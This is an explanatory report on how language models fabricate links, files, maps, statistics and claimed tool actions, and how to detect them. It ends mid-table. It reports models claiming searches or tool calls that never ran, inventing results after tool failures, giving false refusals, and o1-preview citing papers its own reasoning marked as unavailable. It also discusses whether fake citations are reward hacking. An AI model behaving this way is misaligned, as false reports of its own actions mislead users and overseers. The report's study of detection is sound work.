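# Fabricated links, files, maps and statistics in language model outputs, and how to detect them

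## What counts as a fabricated link, file, map or statistic?

Language models, which generate text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece, sometimes answer requests for web links, files, maps or sourced statistics with ones that do not exist. Fabrication means presenting something as existing, retrieved or done when it does not exist, or when no retrieval or action took place. The term implies nothing about intent. Many researchers call the same thing "hallucination".

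In this invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a short report on bicycle crashes in Ghent. The chatbot replies that it has created the report, which the user can download from `sandbox:/mnt/data/crash_report.pdf`. It adds that an interactive map of the crash sites is at `https://maps.example.org/ghent/crashes?year=2024#junctions`, and that, according to the city's 2024 road safety survey, 38% of the crashes happened at junctions.

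The download is real only if a program wrote a PDF containing the report to a disk and the product gives the user a way to fetch it. The map is real only if the address leads to a working page that shows bicycle crashes in Ghent. If the chatbot also claims to have made the map, a program must have built it and put it online. For the percentage to be real, the survey must exist and contain the figure 38%, and the figure must count the same thing (crashes and not injuries, Ghent and not the whole of Flanders). If the chatbot claims to have looked the survey up but no search took place, the lookup is fabricated even if the number is right.

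### Writing about an action and carrying it out

A model on its own can only write. To do anything else, it has to call a tool, which is a program outside the model, such as a search engine or a code runner, that sends back a result. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, a training page for developers, explains that the model returns a structured request, then the developer's code, not the model, runs the function and passes the output back to the model.

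In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, a model answering a weather question receives a temperature of 25 and the unit C from a tool, then writes that the weather in Paris today is 25C. But a model could write the same sentence without calling the tool. Similarly, it could write "I have created the file" whether or not any code ran.

We can tell these cases apart by checking the execution record, a log of which tools the model called and what they returned. The surrounding software, not the model, keeps this log. OpenAI's *Assistants Code Interpreter*, the documentation for a tool that lets a model write and run Python code, gives an example in which the record holds the model's code, `result = 2 + 2`, and, in a separate field, the output `4`, which came from the software that ran the code. ChatGPT users can open a similar log in the Activity panel beside the chat. Willison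 (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, recommends doing so because ChatGPT might claim in the main window to have run a command but cannot fake the logs in the panel.

### The parts of a web address and of a sandbox link

*URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the internet standard for addresses, divides an address into five parts. Mozilla's *What is a URL?* compares a URL to a postal address: the scheme is the postal service, the domain is the town, the path is the building, the parameters are the apartment number, and the fragment is the person who receives the letter. A model can get any one part wrong and the rest right, and the symptoms depend on which part is wrong.

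| Part | In the map link | What it does | Likely result if only this part is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Sets the protocol, the method by which the browser requests the page | The browser does not know how to make the request |
| Authority | `maps.example.org` | Names the server | The browser finds no server and cannot connect |
| Path | `/ghent/crashes` | Tells the server which page to send | The server returns an error |
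| Query | `?year=2024` | Passes extra values to the server | The page may load and ignore the value |
| Fragment | `#junctions` | Points to a spot within the page | The page loads anyway, because the browser never sends this part to the server |

In the bottom two rows, a link can open a real page even though the filter or section that the model describes does not exist. Each server has its own rules for query values, and Mozilla says that only the server's owner can reliably tell whether the server handles them.

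A correctly formed address is not evidence that the page exists. Berners-Lee writes that access is "neither guaranteed nor implied" by an address, and calls it a common misunderstanding that addresses refer only to things one can reach.

A sandbox link has the same structure as a web address but fewer parts. In `sandbox:/mnt/data/crash_report.pdf`, `sandbox` replaces `https`. One slash follows the colon instead of two because the link has no authority, the part that names a server. The rest is the path to the file `crash_report.pdf` in the folder `/mnt/data`. That folder is in a sandbox, a sealed-off temporary workspace where the model's code runs.

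An ordinary browser can't open a sandbox link because it has no protocol for `sandbox` and no server to send a request to. The link is most like `file:///etc/hosts`, which Berners-Lee gives as an example of an address that depends on the user's own machine, except that a sandbox link depends on the chat product's machine. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Correct endpoing for direct access to my files in my ChatGPT Project*, a user tried to build a browser address for such a path and got a message that the format "does not map to a public URL".

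The link works inside a chat product only because the surrounding software replaces it. In OpenAI's example, a message contains the link `sandbox:/mnt/data/shuffled_file.csv`. An annotation outside the visible text gives the link's position in the message (characters 167 to 202) and an ID for the stored file, which the application uses to build a download link. The visible link doesn't include the ID, so it fails when copied into a new browser tab, even though the file is real.

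Real files also disappear. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation, the current version of the tool keeps files in a container, a temporary virtual machine that expires after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI then discards the container's data and cannot recover it. A user who returns after an hour may find a dead link to a report that did exist.

Neither a dead sandbox link nor a missing annotation proves by itself that a file was fabricated. In the forum thread *O3 / o4-mini unable to output files with Code Interpreter tool*, a developer who had switched on the code runner received a message announcing a Word document, with a bare path to `/mnt/data/sample.docx` and no annotation. One explanation in the thread is that the model's instructions for the tool do not cover how to write links that generate annotations. If so, the file may have existed. A file ID counts as evidence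 only when the software supplies it, because a model can invent one in its text, as a developer reports in *How to download a file from OpenAI sandbox created by an agent*.

### Four failures that need different checks

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the most usable definitions for links. A non-resolving link is a web address that returns an error or fails to connect when tested. Rao and colleagues count such an address as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, holds no copy of it from any date. A plainer name for a hallucinated address is an invented link, meaning one that never led to the page the model describes. They tested search-augmented models, which can query the web while writing an answer, and deep research agents, which search and read over many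 steps and then write a long report with citations. Across the ten systems they compared, invented links made up between 3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search) and 13% (the deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro) of links.

Inferring that a page never existed because it has no archived copy can lead to errors in both directions. The archive misses some real pages, and once such a page goes offline, the test counts it as invented. The archive also saves some error pages that servers deliver as if they were normal pages, which can make an invented address look like one that once worked. Rao and colleagues call their figures conservative lower bounds, but they concede in a footnote that missed pages push the count of invented links up, so that description seems too confident.

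A stale link is one that no longer resolves, through ordinary decay of the web, but points to a page that once existed. The model described something real, so the remedy is an archived copy or a fresher search. If the model also claims to have opened the page today, that is a separate claim and may well be false. The equivalent for files is an expired container, but no public archive keeps a copy of the file. Once the container is gone, a link to a real file looks the same as a link to nothing, and the only way to tell them apart is to check the execution record.

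A link can also open but lead to a real source that does not support the claim, which is called an unsupported citation. In the Ghent example, the survey might exist but give 38% as the share of serious injuries at junctions. Testing the address will not reveal this, so someone has to read the survey. Rao and colleagues keep two related problems separate from their link counts: quotations that do not appear on the cited page, and bibliographic entries with wrong authors or nonexistent document identifiers. An unsupported citation lacks grounding, which means tying a statement to a retrieved document, database entry or tool result. Similarly, a map may load perfectly but put a hospital on the wrong street. Checking this requires comparing the marker with a gazetteer, a database of place names and their coordinates.

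Finally, a model may claim an action it never took, such as "I searched the city's records" or "I have booked the room", without giving a link or file to check. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a paper on models that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, lists this as a type of reasoning failure. In its example, the model writes that it cannot call the tools and will assume the log shows a refused connection, then treats the assumed log as an observed one in its final answer. The paper's annotators look for a tool message that matches the claim.

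Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found a less conspicuous form of fabrication in agents, which are models that call tools in a loop until a task is finished. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, and the software running the loop ended a session as soon as a final answer appeared. When a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, the software accepted the answer and discarded the request, and the answer gave a result that no tool had returned. Gurram attributes this to the model and the software together.

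The right check depends on whether the action should have changed anything. A booking, for example, should add an event to a calendar. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) grades agents on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar by comparing the contents of the database before and after the task. If an agent claims to have created an event but the database contains no new event, the claim is false. The comparison also reveals changes that nobody asked for. A search or lookup normally changes nothing in the system it queries, so the remaining evidence is the execution record.

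A record that a model called a tool is not enough to show that the result it reports is real. Someone also has to check what the tool returned. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studies calls that ran but returned nothing usable. In its worked example, a user asks for an account balance, and the tool reports success but returns the garbled value `#Zx!!`. An honest answer would say that the value is unreadable. A model that answers "The current balance is $4,182.30" has fabricated the result, even though it did make the call.

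### The same sentence in two products

Whether "here is an interactive map" is a fabrication depends on the tools available in that session. If the model can run code and the product can display the files the code writes, the sentence may be true. Without tools, the model can link to a map that somebody else made or write code that the user could save and open as a map, but it cannot have built a map and put it online.

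For developers who use OpenAI's models directly, the code runner works only if the developer lists it among the tools in the request, and even then the model decides when to use it. If the tool is missing, that can refute the model's claim to have made a file, but the claim may be false even when the tool is listed. In the forum thread *Retrieve OpenAI LLM Generated Documents Using Responses API*, a user reported that ChatGPT made a downloadable PowerPoint file, but the same request through the user's own program, which did not use the code runner, returned download links that did not work. This is one person's account, but it fits the documentation.

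The way the software connects a model to its tools also affects how often the model calls them. In Gurram's tests, the open model Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs when it had to write its requests as plain text and in 93.5% when it used a built-in format for tool calls.

Products change too, sometimes without notice. In January 2026 Willison asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2 Thinking, for twenty years of air quality data for Los Angeles. It found a spreadsheet on the web, downloaded it into its container and analysed it. Willison could find no documentation for the download tool, so he asked ChatGPT to describe it, and his tests supported the description. A reader who relied on the published documentation might have wrongly concluded that the download was fabricated.

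Whether a refusal is honest also depends on the available tools. Sethi and colleagues count "I am not able to access account balances" as dishonest when the session includes a tool for that purpose and the tool merely failed. They check every refusal against the tool's declared purpose. In 336 of their 1,024 test items, the user asks for something outside that purpose, so a refusal that cites the limit is true.

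## Why do language models invent sources and outputs?

A language model first learns to write during pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The web addresses in that collection follow a few patterns. They start with `https://`, a Belgian city's domain often ends in `.be`, and the path often repeats words from the page's title. A model learns these patterns easily because they recur on millions of pages. But it usually can't work out the exact address of a particular page on the city's site from other addresses, because somebody at the city chose it, perhaps with a serial number at the end.

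Language models can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but rare facts generally can't be inferred from a pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with pet photos. A program trained on enough photos labelled "cat" or "dog" learns to tell them apart. If the labels are the pets' birthdays instead, the program will always make errors, because nothing in a photo reveals the date.

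### Small errors in a long string

Suppose a web address has eight parts, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that the whole address is right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At 0.99 per part, it rises to 92%. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any model, because real parts aren't independent. For example, a model that has seen a famous address thousands of times will reproduce all of it.

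References go wrong in the same way. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT gave the right university, Carnegie Mellon, and a year that was off by one, but it gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" instead of "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". The false title would not seem odd even to a reader who knew the field. DeepSeek and Llama got both the title and the university wrong.

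Kalai and colleagues turn the pet-birthday intuition into a theorem. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, then imagine a classifier that has to tell them apart, with half its examples drawn from valid training text and half from random errors. Any language model can do this job: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The theorem then says:

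error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts. δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and how often such texts really occur. Both subtracted terms are usually small, because wrong answers tend to far outnumber right ones (each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one) and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if the classifier is wrong 30% of the time, the model will produce errors at least about 60% of the time.

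Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of meeting something new from the share of items in a sample that had appeared only once. The paper doesn't cover web addresses, but the result should carry over to links deep inside a site, which often appear once or never in the training data and have far more plausible wrong versions than the 364 wrong dates for a birthday.

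One objection is that the theory defines truth oddly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that could appear in the documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. This matters for links because a model can sometimes build a working address it has never seen by following a site's naming scheme. The 2025 paper partly avoids the problem by defining errors separately and assuming the training text contains none.

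The theorem covers models fresh from pretraining, and it doesn't make fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and output "I don't know" for everything else. Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them from producing falsehoods. The theorem doesn't explain why so many fabrications survive that training.

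### Why a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. The eight-part address above has an expected score of 0.43, compared with 0 for an honest refusal. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

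OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, show how this favours guessing. The last column shows the scores for the same answers if each error loses 1 point.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Points per 100 questions, errors free | Points per 100 questions, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

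On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty for wrong answers, it scores far lower than the other model, and a model that declined every question would outscore both.

The proposed remedy is to state the cost of an error in the question itself. The tester picks a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. An answer with confidence p then has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 60% confident should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.2, and answering pays. The address with a 43% chance of being right would now score about −1.28. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of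 2 for t = 0.75. This looks like a slip, as the paper's own formula gives 3.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, has the correct figure and adds an experiment. The researchers gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how answers would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

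The same experiment tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. When the scoring was stated, the safeguard improved results at every penalty. A developer who wants to top an accuracy leaderboard therefore has a reason to leave it out.

### Objections to the grading argument

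Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, objects in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model answering "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either. The scoring rule discourages this, because at t = 0.75 a model that is 90% confident gives up 0.6 expected points by declining to answer. Getting the balance right in training is harder. *KARL* (2026) warns of "abstention collapse" when the training reward is fixed at 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error.

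A more serious objection is that leaderboards don't train models. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers choose data and methods by their leaderboard scores, which has a similar effect. The link is often more direct, because the training reward itself can have the same form as the tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of training on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, where any response without the matching number earns zero, whether it is a refusal or a wrong answer. When *KARL* trained models on factual questions with a right-or-wrong reward, accuracy improved and abstention disappeared. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead gave full marks for admitting uncertainty, and the model Qwen3-8B went from rarely abstaining to declining 55.2% of the questions in one test. In both cases the reward changed how often the model guessed, which is good evidence for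 the core of the argument.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing useful, a grader that only marks answers right or wrong still rewards guessing over admitting that the search failed.

None of this shows that rewards cause invented references in particular. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested that more directly. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself, for example by producing text that looks well sourced. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some only pretrained and others trained further. A third of the questions had well-known citations as answers, a third had obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation.

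Further training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the models with further training but lowered it in the three original pretrained models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. To check whether the models were inventing more just because they were writing more, Naboulsi also asked for longer answers without mentioning citations. Asking for citations still had the larger effect, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the preregistered one.

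Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. If rewards were the cause, the rise should have been largest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. A model that has learned to follow instructions may simply supply citations because the user asked for them. Naboulsi found that an automated scorer that checked only the surface features of citations, not whether they existed, scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time because it contained more citations. That shows how a reward like this could encourage fabrication, but the study didn't change any model's reward. The exact fabrication rates are also somewhat uncertain because the automated judge sometimes failed to find real works and counted them as fabricated.

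### Reasoning and invented tool use

Models also report actions they never took. Missing training data may explain why a model invents a survey's web address, but it is a poor explanation for invented actions, because the text a model receives at the start of a session lists its tools.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training a model to reason, or write out intermediate steps before answering, makes it invent tool use more often. The paper follows up reports about OpenAI's o3, including one by the research group Transluce. Its test has 296 questions, each paired with the only tool that could answer it, and comes in two versions. In the no-tool version, the model has no tools, but the user asks for one by name, such as `get_restaurant_address` to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant. Qwen2.5-7B replied that it had used the tool and that the restaurant was at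 "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the irrelevant-tool version, the model has one tool that can't help, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. It counted a response as hallucinated if the tested model claimed that the missing tool existed, used it, made up a replacement or simply answered the question. It accepted responses that called the tool unavailable or only explained how someone who had the tool might use it. Yin and colleagues checked some of the judgments by hand and agreed with "the vast majority", but they give no figure.

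| Model | Comparison | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before and after training to call tools, without reasoning | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before and after training to reason, then call tools | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off and on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | Standard and reasoning versions | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
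| DeepSeek, 671 billion parameters | V3 and R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | Standard and reasoning versions | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The differences are in the same direction in every comparison, but their sizes vary a lot. For Qwen3-8B, the rise in the no-tool version is about four responses out of 296. The irrelevant-tool column counts a pointless call to a calculator the same as an invented weather report. The no-tool column is closer to what this report means by fabrication, although a user who names a tool as if it existed is asking a leading question.

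The first two rows give the most informative comparison. Yin and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks with the same reward, once with written reasoning and once without. They conclude that the rise is associated more with the reasoning step than with training in general. But the version with reasoning also learned the tasks better (its final reward was 0.45, against 0.28), so it may just have developed a stronger habit of calling tools. Every training task came with the tools needed to solve it, so stating that a tool was missing could never earn a reward.

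Habit can't fully explain invented tool use, though, because it also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model on maths problems without tools. That fits the grading argument, since refusals earned nothing in that training either. The tool training didn't cause a general breakdown either, since the model's score on an instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. But when the model had no tools, explicitly telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the rate of invented tool use only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

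The paper also suggests a mechanism inside the model. After the maths training, the model's internal activity had changed much more on tool questions than on maths questions, as if training one skill had damaged the other. But after the tool training, which had the large effect on fabrication, activity had changed about equally on both. Yin and colleagues acknowledge they don't have a full causal account.

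*The Reasoning Trap* shows only that, in the models tested, reasoning went together with more false claims and pointless tool calls when the right tool was missing. This doesn't mean that reasoning makes models less truthful overall. Reasoning somewhat reduced hallucination on HalluHard, a test built on conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. The gains were limited because models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims to get wrong.

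### Error, guess or lie?

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that hallucinations are guesses. A student who doesn't know who negotiated a treaty could write "John Smith" and would very occasionally be right. Most students are too embarrassed to try this, but embarrassment doesn't stop a model, and training rewards lucky guesses. The essay's original title called hallucinations lies, partly because researchers had found that internal features related to deception were active during them. People usually reserve "lie" for a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead, and the author dropped the word because the model has no better answer to hide.

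"Guess" describes an invented birthday well, but it fits an invented reference less well. When a user asks for sources and the model can't look any up, the better answer is that it can't. The word fits a claimed action worst of all, because "I used the tool and found the address" is a false report of what happened in the session rather than a guess about the restaurant.

OpenAI looked for knowing fabrication in o1-preview, one of its early reasoning models. The system card for o1, a safety report released with that model in December 2024, describes the test (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, to check o1-preview's reasoning and answers to artificial prompts for signs of deception. GPT-4o flagged 180 of 102,443 responses. In 43 responses, or 0.04% of the total, o1-preview had made something up and its reasoning contained evidence that it was aware of this. OpenAI calls these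 "intentional hallucinations". They occurred mainly when a prompt asked for articles, websites or books that the model couldn't check without internet access.

In one example, a user who had been discussing detectors asked for papers on the problem. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning suggested that it knew it couldn't find references, but it still cited a 2018 article on X-ray optics in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, with authors, volume and page numbers. OpenAI couldn't find the article in a quick search.

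The 0.04% figure is a share of all prompts, most of which presumably didn't ask for sources. The rate among requests for references could be much higher, but OpenAI doesn't give it. The monitor was also only 92% accurate on a small test set. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses, it would have raised over 8,000 false alarms. It raised at most 180, so its mistakes may mostly have been missed cases, which would make 43 an undercount. The figure also comes from a 2024 model working without web search, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in today's products.

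Even a perfect monitor could only report what the reasoning contains, and OpenAI calls it an open research question whether written reasoning accurately reflects how a model reaches its answer. If the reasoning mentions that no sources are available and the answer then lists four papers without a warning, the model has presented as real something its own reasoning had marked as doubtful. That is stronger evidence than a wrong answer alone, and "error" seems too weak a word for it. But it doesn't show why the model did it. OpenAI reports no case in which o1 tried to deceive a user for any reason other than satisfying the request, and a model that fills in references because the user asked for them would produce the same reasoning and answer as one that meant to mislead. Reasoning with no such admission also proves little, since a model can fabricate without writing down any doubts.

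Measurements of internal activity haven't settled whether models fabricate knowingly. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell correct responses from hallucinated ones by the model's internal activity, and in the later layers it was right about 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The activity therefore differs somewhat between the two, but this doesn't show that the model is aware of fabricating, let alone that it intends to. Naboulsi makes no claim of deception because that would require evidence that a model distinguishes between what it believes and what it reports, which counting fabricated citations can't provide.

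## How often are the links and references invented?

The rate depends mainly on whether the model can look things up. Rao and colleagues tested systems with web search and found that they invented between 3% and 13% of their links. Models that list scholarly papers from memory do much worse, with published rates from about 10% to over 90%, although some of those rates include real papers with garbled titles.

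### Links from models that can search

Rao and colleagues tested the links in answers to DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. The DRBench team had already collected answers from 23 systems, and Rao and colleagues analysed those from ten. They report a total of 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269, so the larger figure presumably includes some of the others. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

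| System | Links tested | Non-resolving | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% (1.7–4.4) | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% (2.4–4.1) | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% (3.0–4.1) | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% (3.7–5.4) | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% (3.8–5.9) | 1.1% |
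| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% (3.0–7.7) | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% (4.7–10.5) | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% (6.0–11.4) | 0% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% (6.2–11.6) | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% (12.7–13.9) | 5.2% |

These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions have replaced most of them. The range of 3% to 13% also excludes three systems whose links were all classed as invented (Doubao's deep research agent, Gensee's search agent and an Nvidia research assistant). Rao and colleagues dropped them because the pattern suggested that they hadn't really searched the web. That may be a good reason to distrust the data, but anyone using a product that doesn't really search would still get invented links.

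The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the patterns of several pages it has read into a plausible new address. But the study doesn't establish that agents in general invent more links, because it covered only two, and only Google's invented a larger share than search-augmented models from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 13.3% of its links as an agent and 4.8% with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% and OpenAI's search-augmented models invented 5.4% to 8.8%. Google's agent also supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's results.

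Agents write much longer reports, so readers have more to check. Gemini's agent gave 113 links per task, so a typical report would contain about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent gave 41, of which one or two would be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search gave about 16 links per answer, and fewer than one would be invented on average.

The zeros in the last column are surprising. The four OpenAI search-augmented models produced roughly 110 dead links between them, and the Wayback Machine had no copy of any. A search engine with a slightly outdated index should sometimes return pages that have since gone offline, and more than 60% of the dead links from the two Claude models and OpenAI's agent led to such pages. Rao and colleagues therefore think the four models may have written some addresses without taking them from search results, though they can't inspect the products to confirm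 it. An exact zero for four models from one company could also have a technical cause. For example, if the addresses carried a tracking tag, the archive lookup might have missed existing copies. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

### Dead links by field

Rao and colleagues also put 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The models gave 168,021 web addresses, of which 8.2% did not resolve. The rate was 9.4% for Claude, 4.2% for Gemini and 8.5% for GPT-5.1.

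The paper's summary mentions this test alongside the range of 3% to 13%, but the paper doesn't report what share of these addresses were invented. The addresses also came from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers. A dead address may therefore come from an error by the search engine, and the differences between fields show how often links were dead, not how often they were invented.

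Business had the lowest rate, at 5.4%, and theology the highest, at 11.4%, though theology's interval is wide (8.1% to 14.6%). Medicine had the third highest, at 10.8%, mostly because of Claude, whose rate there was 17.4%, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini. Claude's rate in mathematics was only 4.0%. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear more often because clinical guidelines change and healthcare organisations restructure their websites.

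The ranking of the three models is uncertain. When a simpler link test was run on 435 of the same questions, GPT-5.1's rate was 16.0% instead of 8.5%, and Claude's was 4.9% instead of 9.4%. Rao and colleagues also counted all Reddit pages as live after opening some by hand, because Reddit blocks rapid automated checks. Reddit accounts for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's addresses, and excluding it raises the model's rate from 8.5% to 10.4%.

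### Why Ahrefs found far fewer errors

Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, counted error pages among 16 million web addresses from AI products and got much lower figures. *New Study* (Law, 2025) describes the two tests.

One test covered links that people had clicked, which Ahrefs identified with its software for recording visits to websites. It counted a visit as an error if the page's title contained "not found" or "404", the code for a missing page. The other test covered every link the products had cited in a database of prompts and answers, whether or not anyone clicked it. Ahrefs looked up the status of each address in the records of its crawler, a program that continually visits web pages. It ran the same checks on links from Google Search for comparison.

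| Product | Errors among clicked links | Errors among cited links |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.01% | 2.38% |
| Claude | 0.58% | not tested |
| Copilot | 0.34% | 0.54% |
| Perplexity | 0.31% | 0.87% |
| Gemini | 0.21% | 0.86% |
| Mistral | 0.12% | not tested |
| Google Search (baseline) | 0.15% | 0.84% |

The baselines are the most useful part of the study, because some links stop working whatever their source, and Rao and colleagues have no comparable baselines. Perplexity and Gemini cited dead pages about as often as Google's top 20 results did. Law thinks this may be because both draw on Google's index. ChatGPT's rate was nearly three times the baseline for cited links and almost seven times the baseline for clicked ones.

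Law reports that AI assistants send visitors to missing pages 2.87 times as often as Google. That figure gives the six products equal weight, so Mistral, with 6,760 addresses, counts as much as ChatGPT, with 8.3 million. Pooling the addresses instead gives an error rate of 0.88%, almost six times Google's.

Ahrefs didn't check an archive, so its errors include links that once worked as well as invented ones. That should make its figures higher than a count of invented links alone, but several other differences reduce them, and they end up lower.

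Ahrefs' error rate for cited links may be too low, mainly because an address that never existed is unlikely to be in a crawler's records. Ahrefs had a status for only 62% of the addresses that ChatGPT cited. If one in ten of the others were invented, the error rate would be about 5% instead of 2.4%. The test of clicked links also misses some invented addresses, because it only covers visits to websites that use Ahrefs' software, and a link to an invented domain leads to no website. Rao and colleagues also counted more kinds of failure, including server errors and failed connections.

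The samples differ too. The DRBench prompts call for long research reports that need many specialised sources, while people's clicks come from answers to whatever they asked. Ahrefs names products but not model versions, so readers can't match its figures to particular models. Ahrefs found that 0.86% of the links Gemini cited led to missing pages, and the DRBench test found that 5.9% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro with search did not resolve, but both figures could be right.

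Ahrefs has a commercial interest in the subject, and its article ends by announcing a feature that finds hallucinated links. But Law also plays down the problem, noting that AI assistants supply only about 0.25% of a website's traffic. For research use, Rao and colleagues' figures are the better guide because they separate invented links from stale ones and come from the kind of question a researcher would ask.

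### References written from memory

A model with a search tool can copy an address or title from the results, but a model without one has to reconstruct the whole reference from memory. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Kevin Wu and colleagues in which models without web access answered medical questions and gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time. That implies failure rates of 30% to 60%, compared with 5% to 18% for the search-equipped systems on DRBench.

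The contrast is even clearer in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), where models chose which papers to cite from a set they were shown. On average, no model invented more than 1.2% of its references, and the rates were 0.36% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.22% for GPT-5 mini.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested the same two models without search and reports rates of 56.8% and 11.4%. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't precisely measure how much a supplied list helps, but the different tasks are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

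Naser's audit covers 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized models, on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program looked up each reference in three scholarly databases and scored the match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. Naser counts anything below 80 as invented in the main results, and lowers that threshold to 65 in a second analysis.

| Model, without search | Counted as invented, strict rule | Counted as invented, looser rule |
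|---|---|---|
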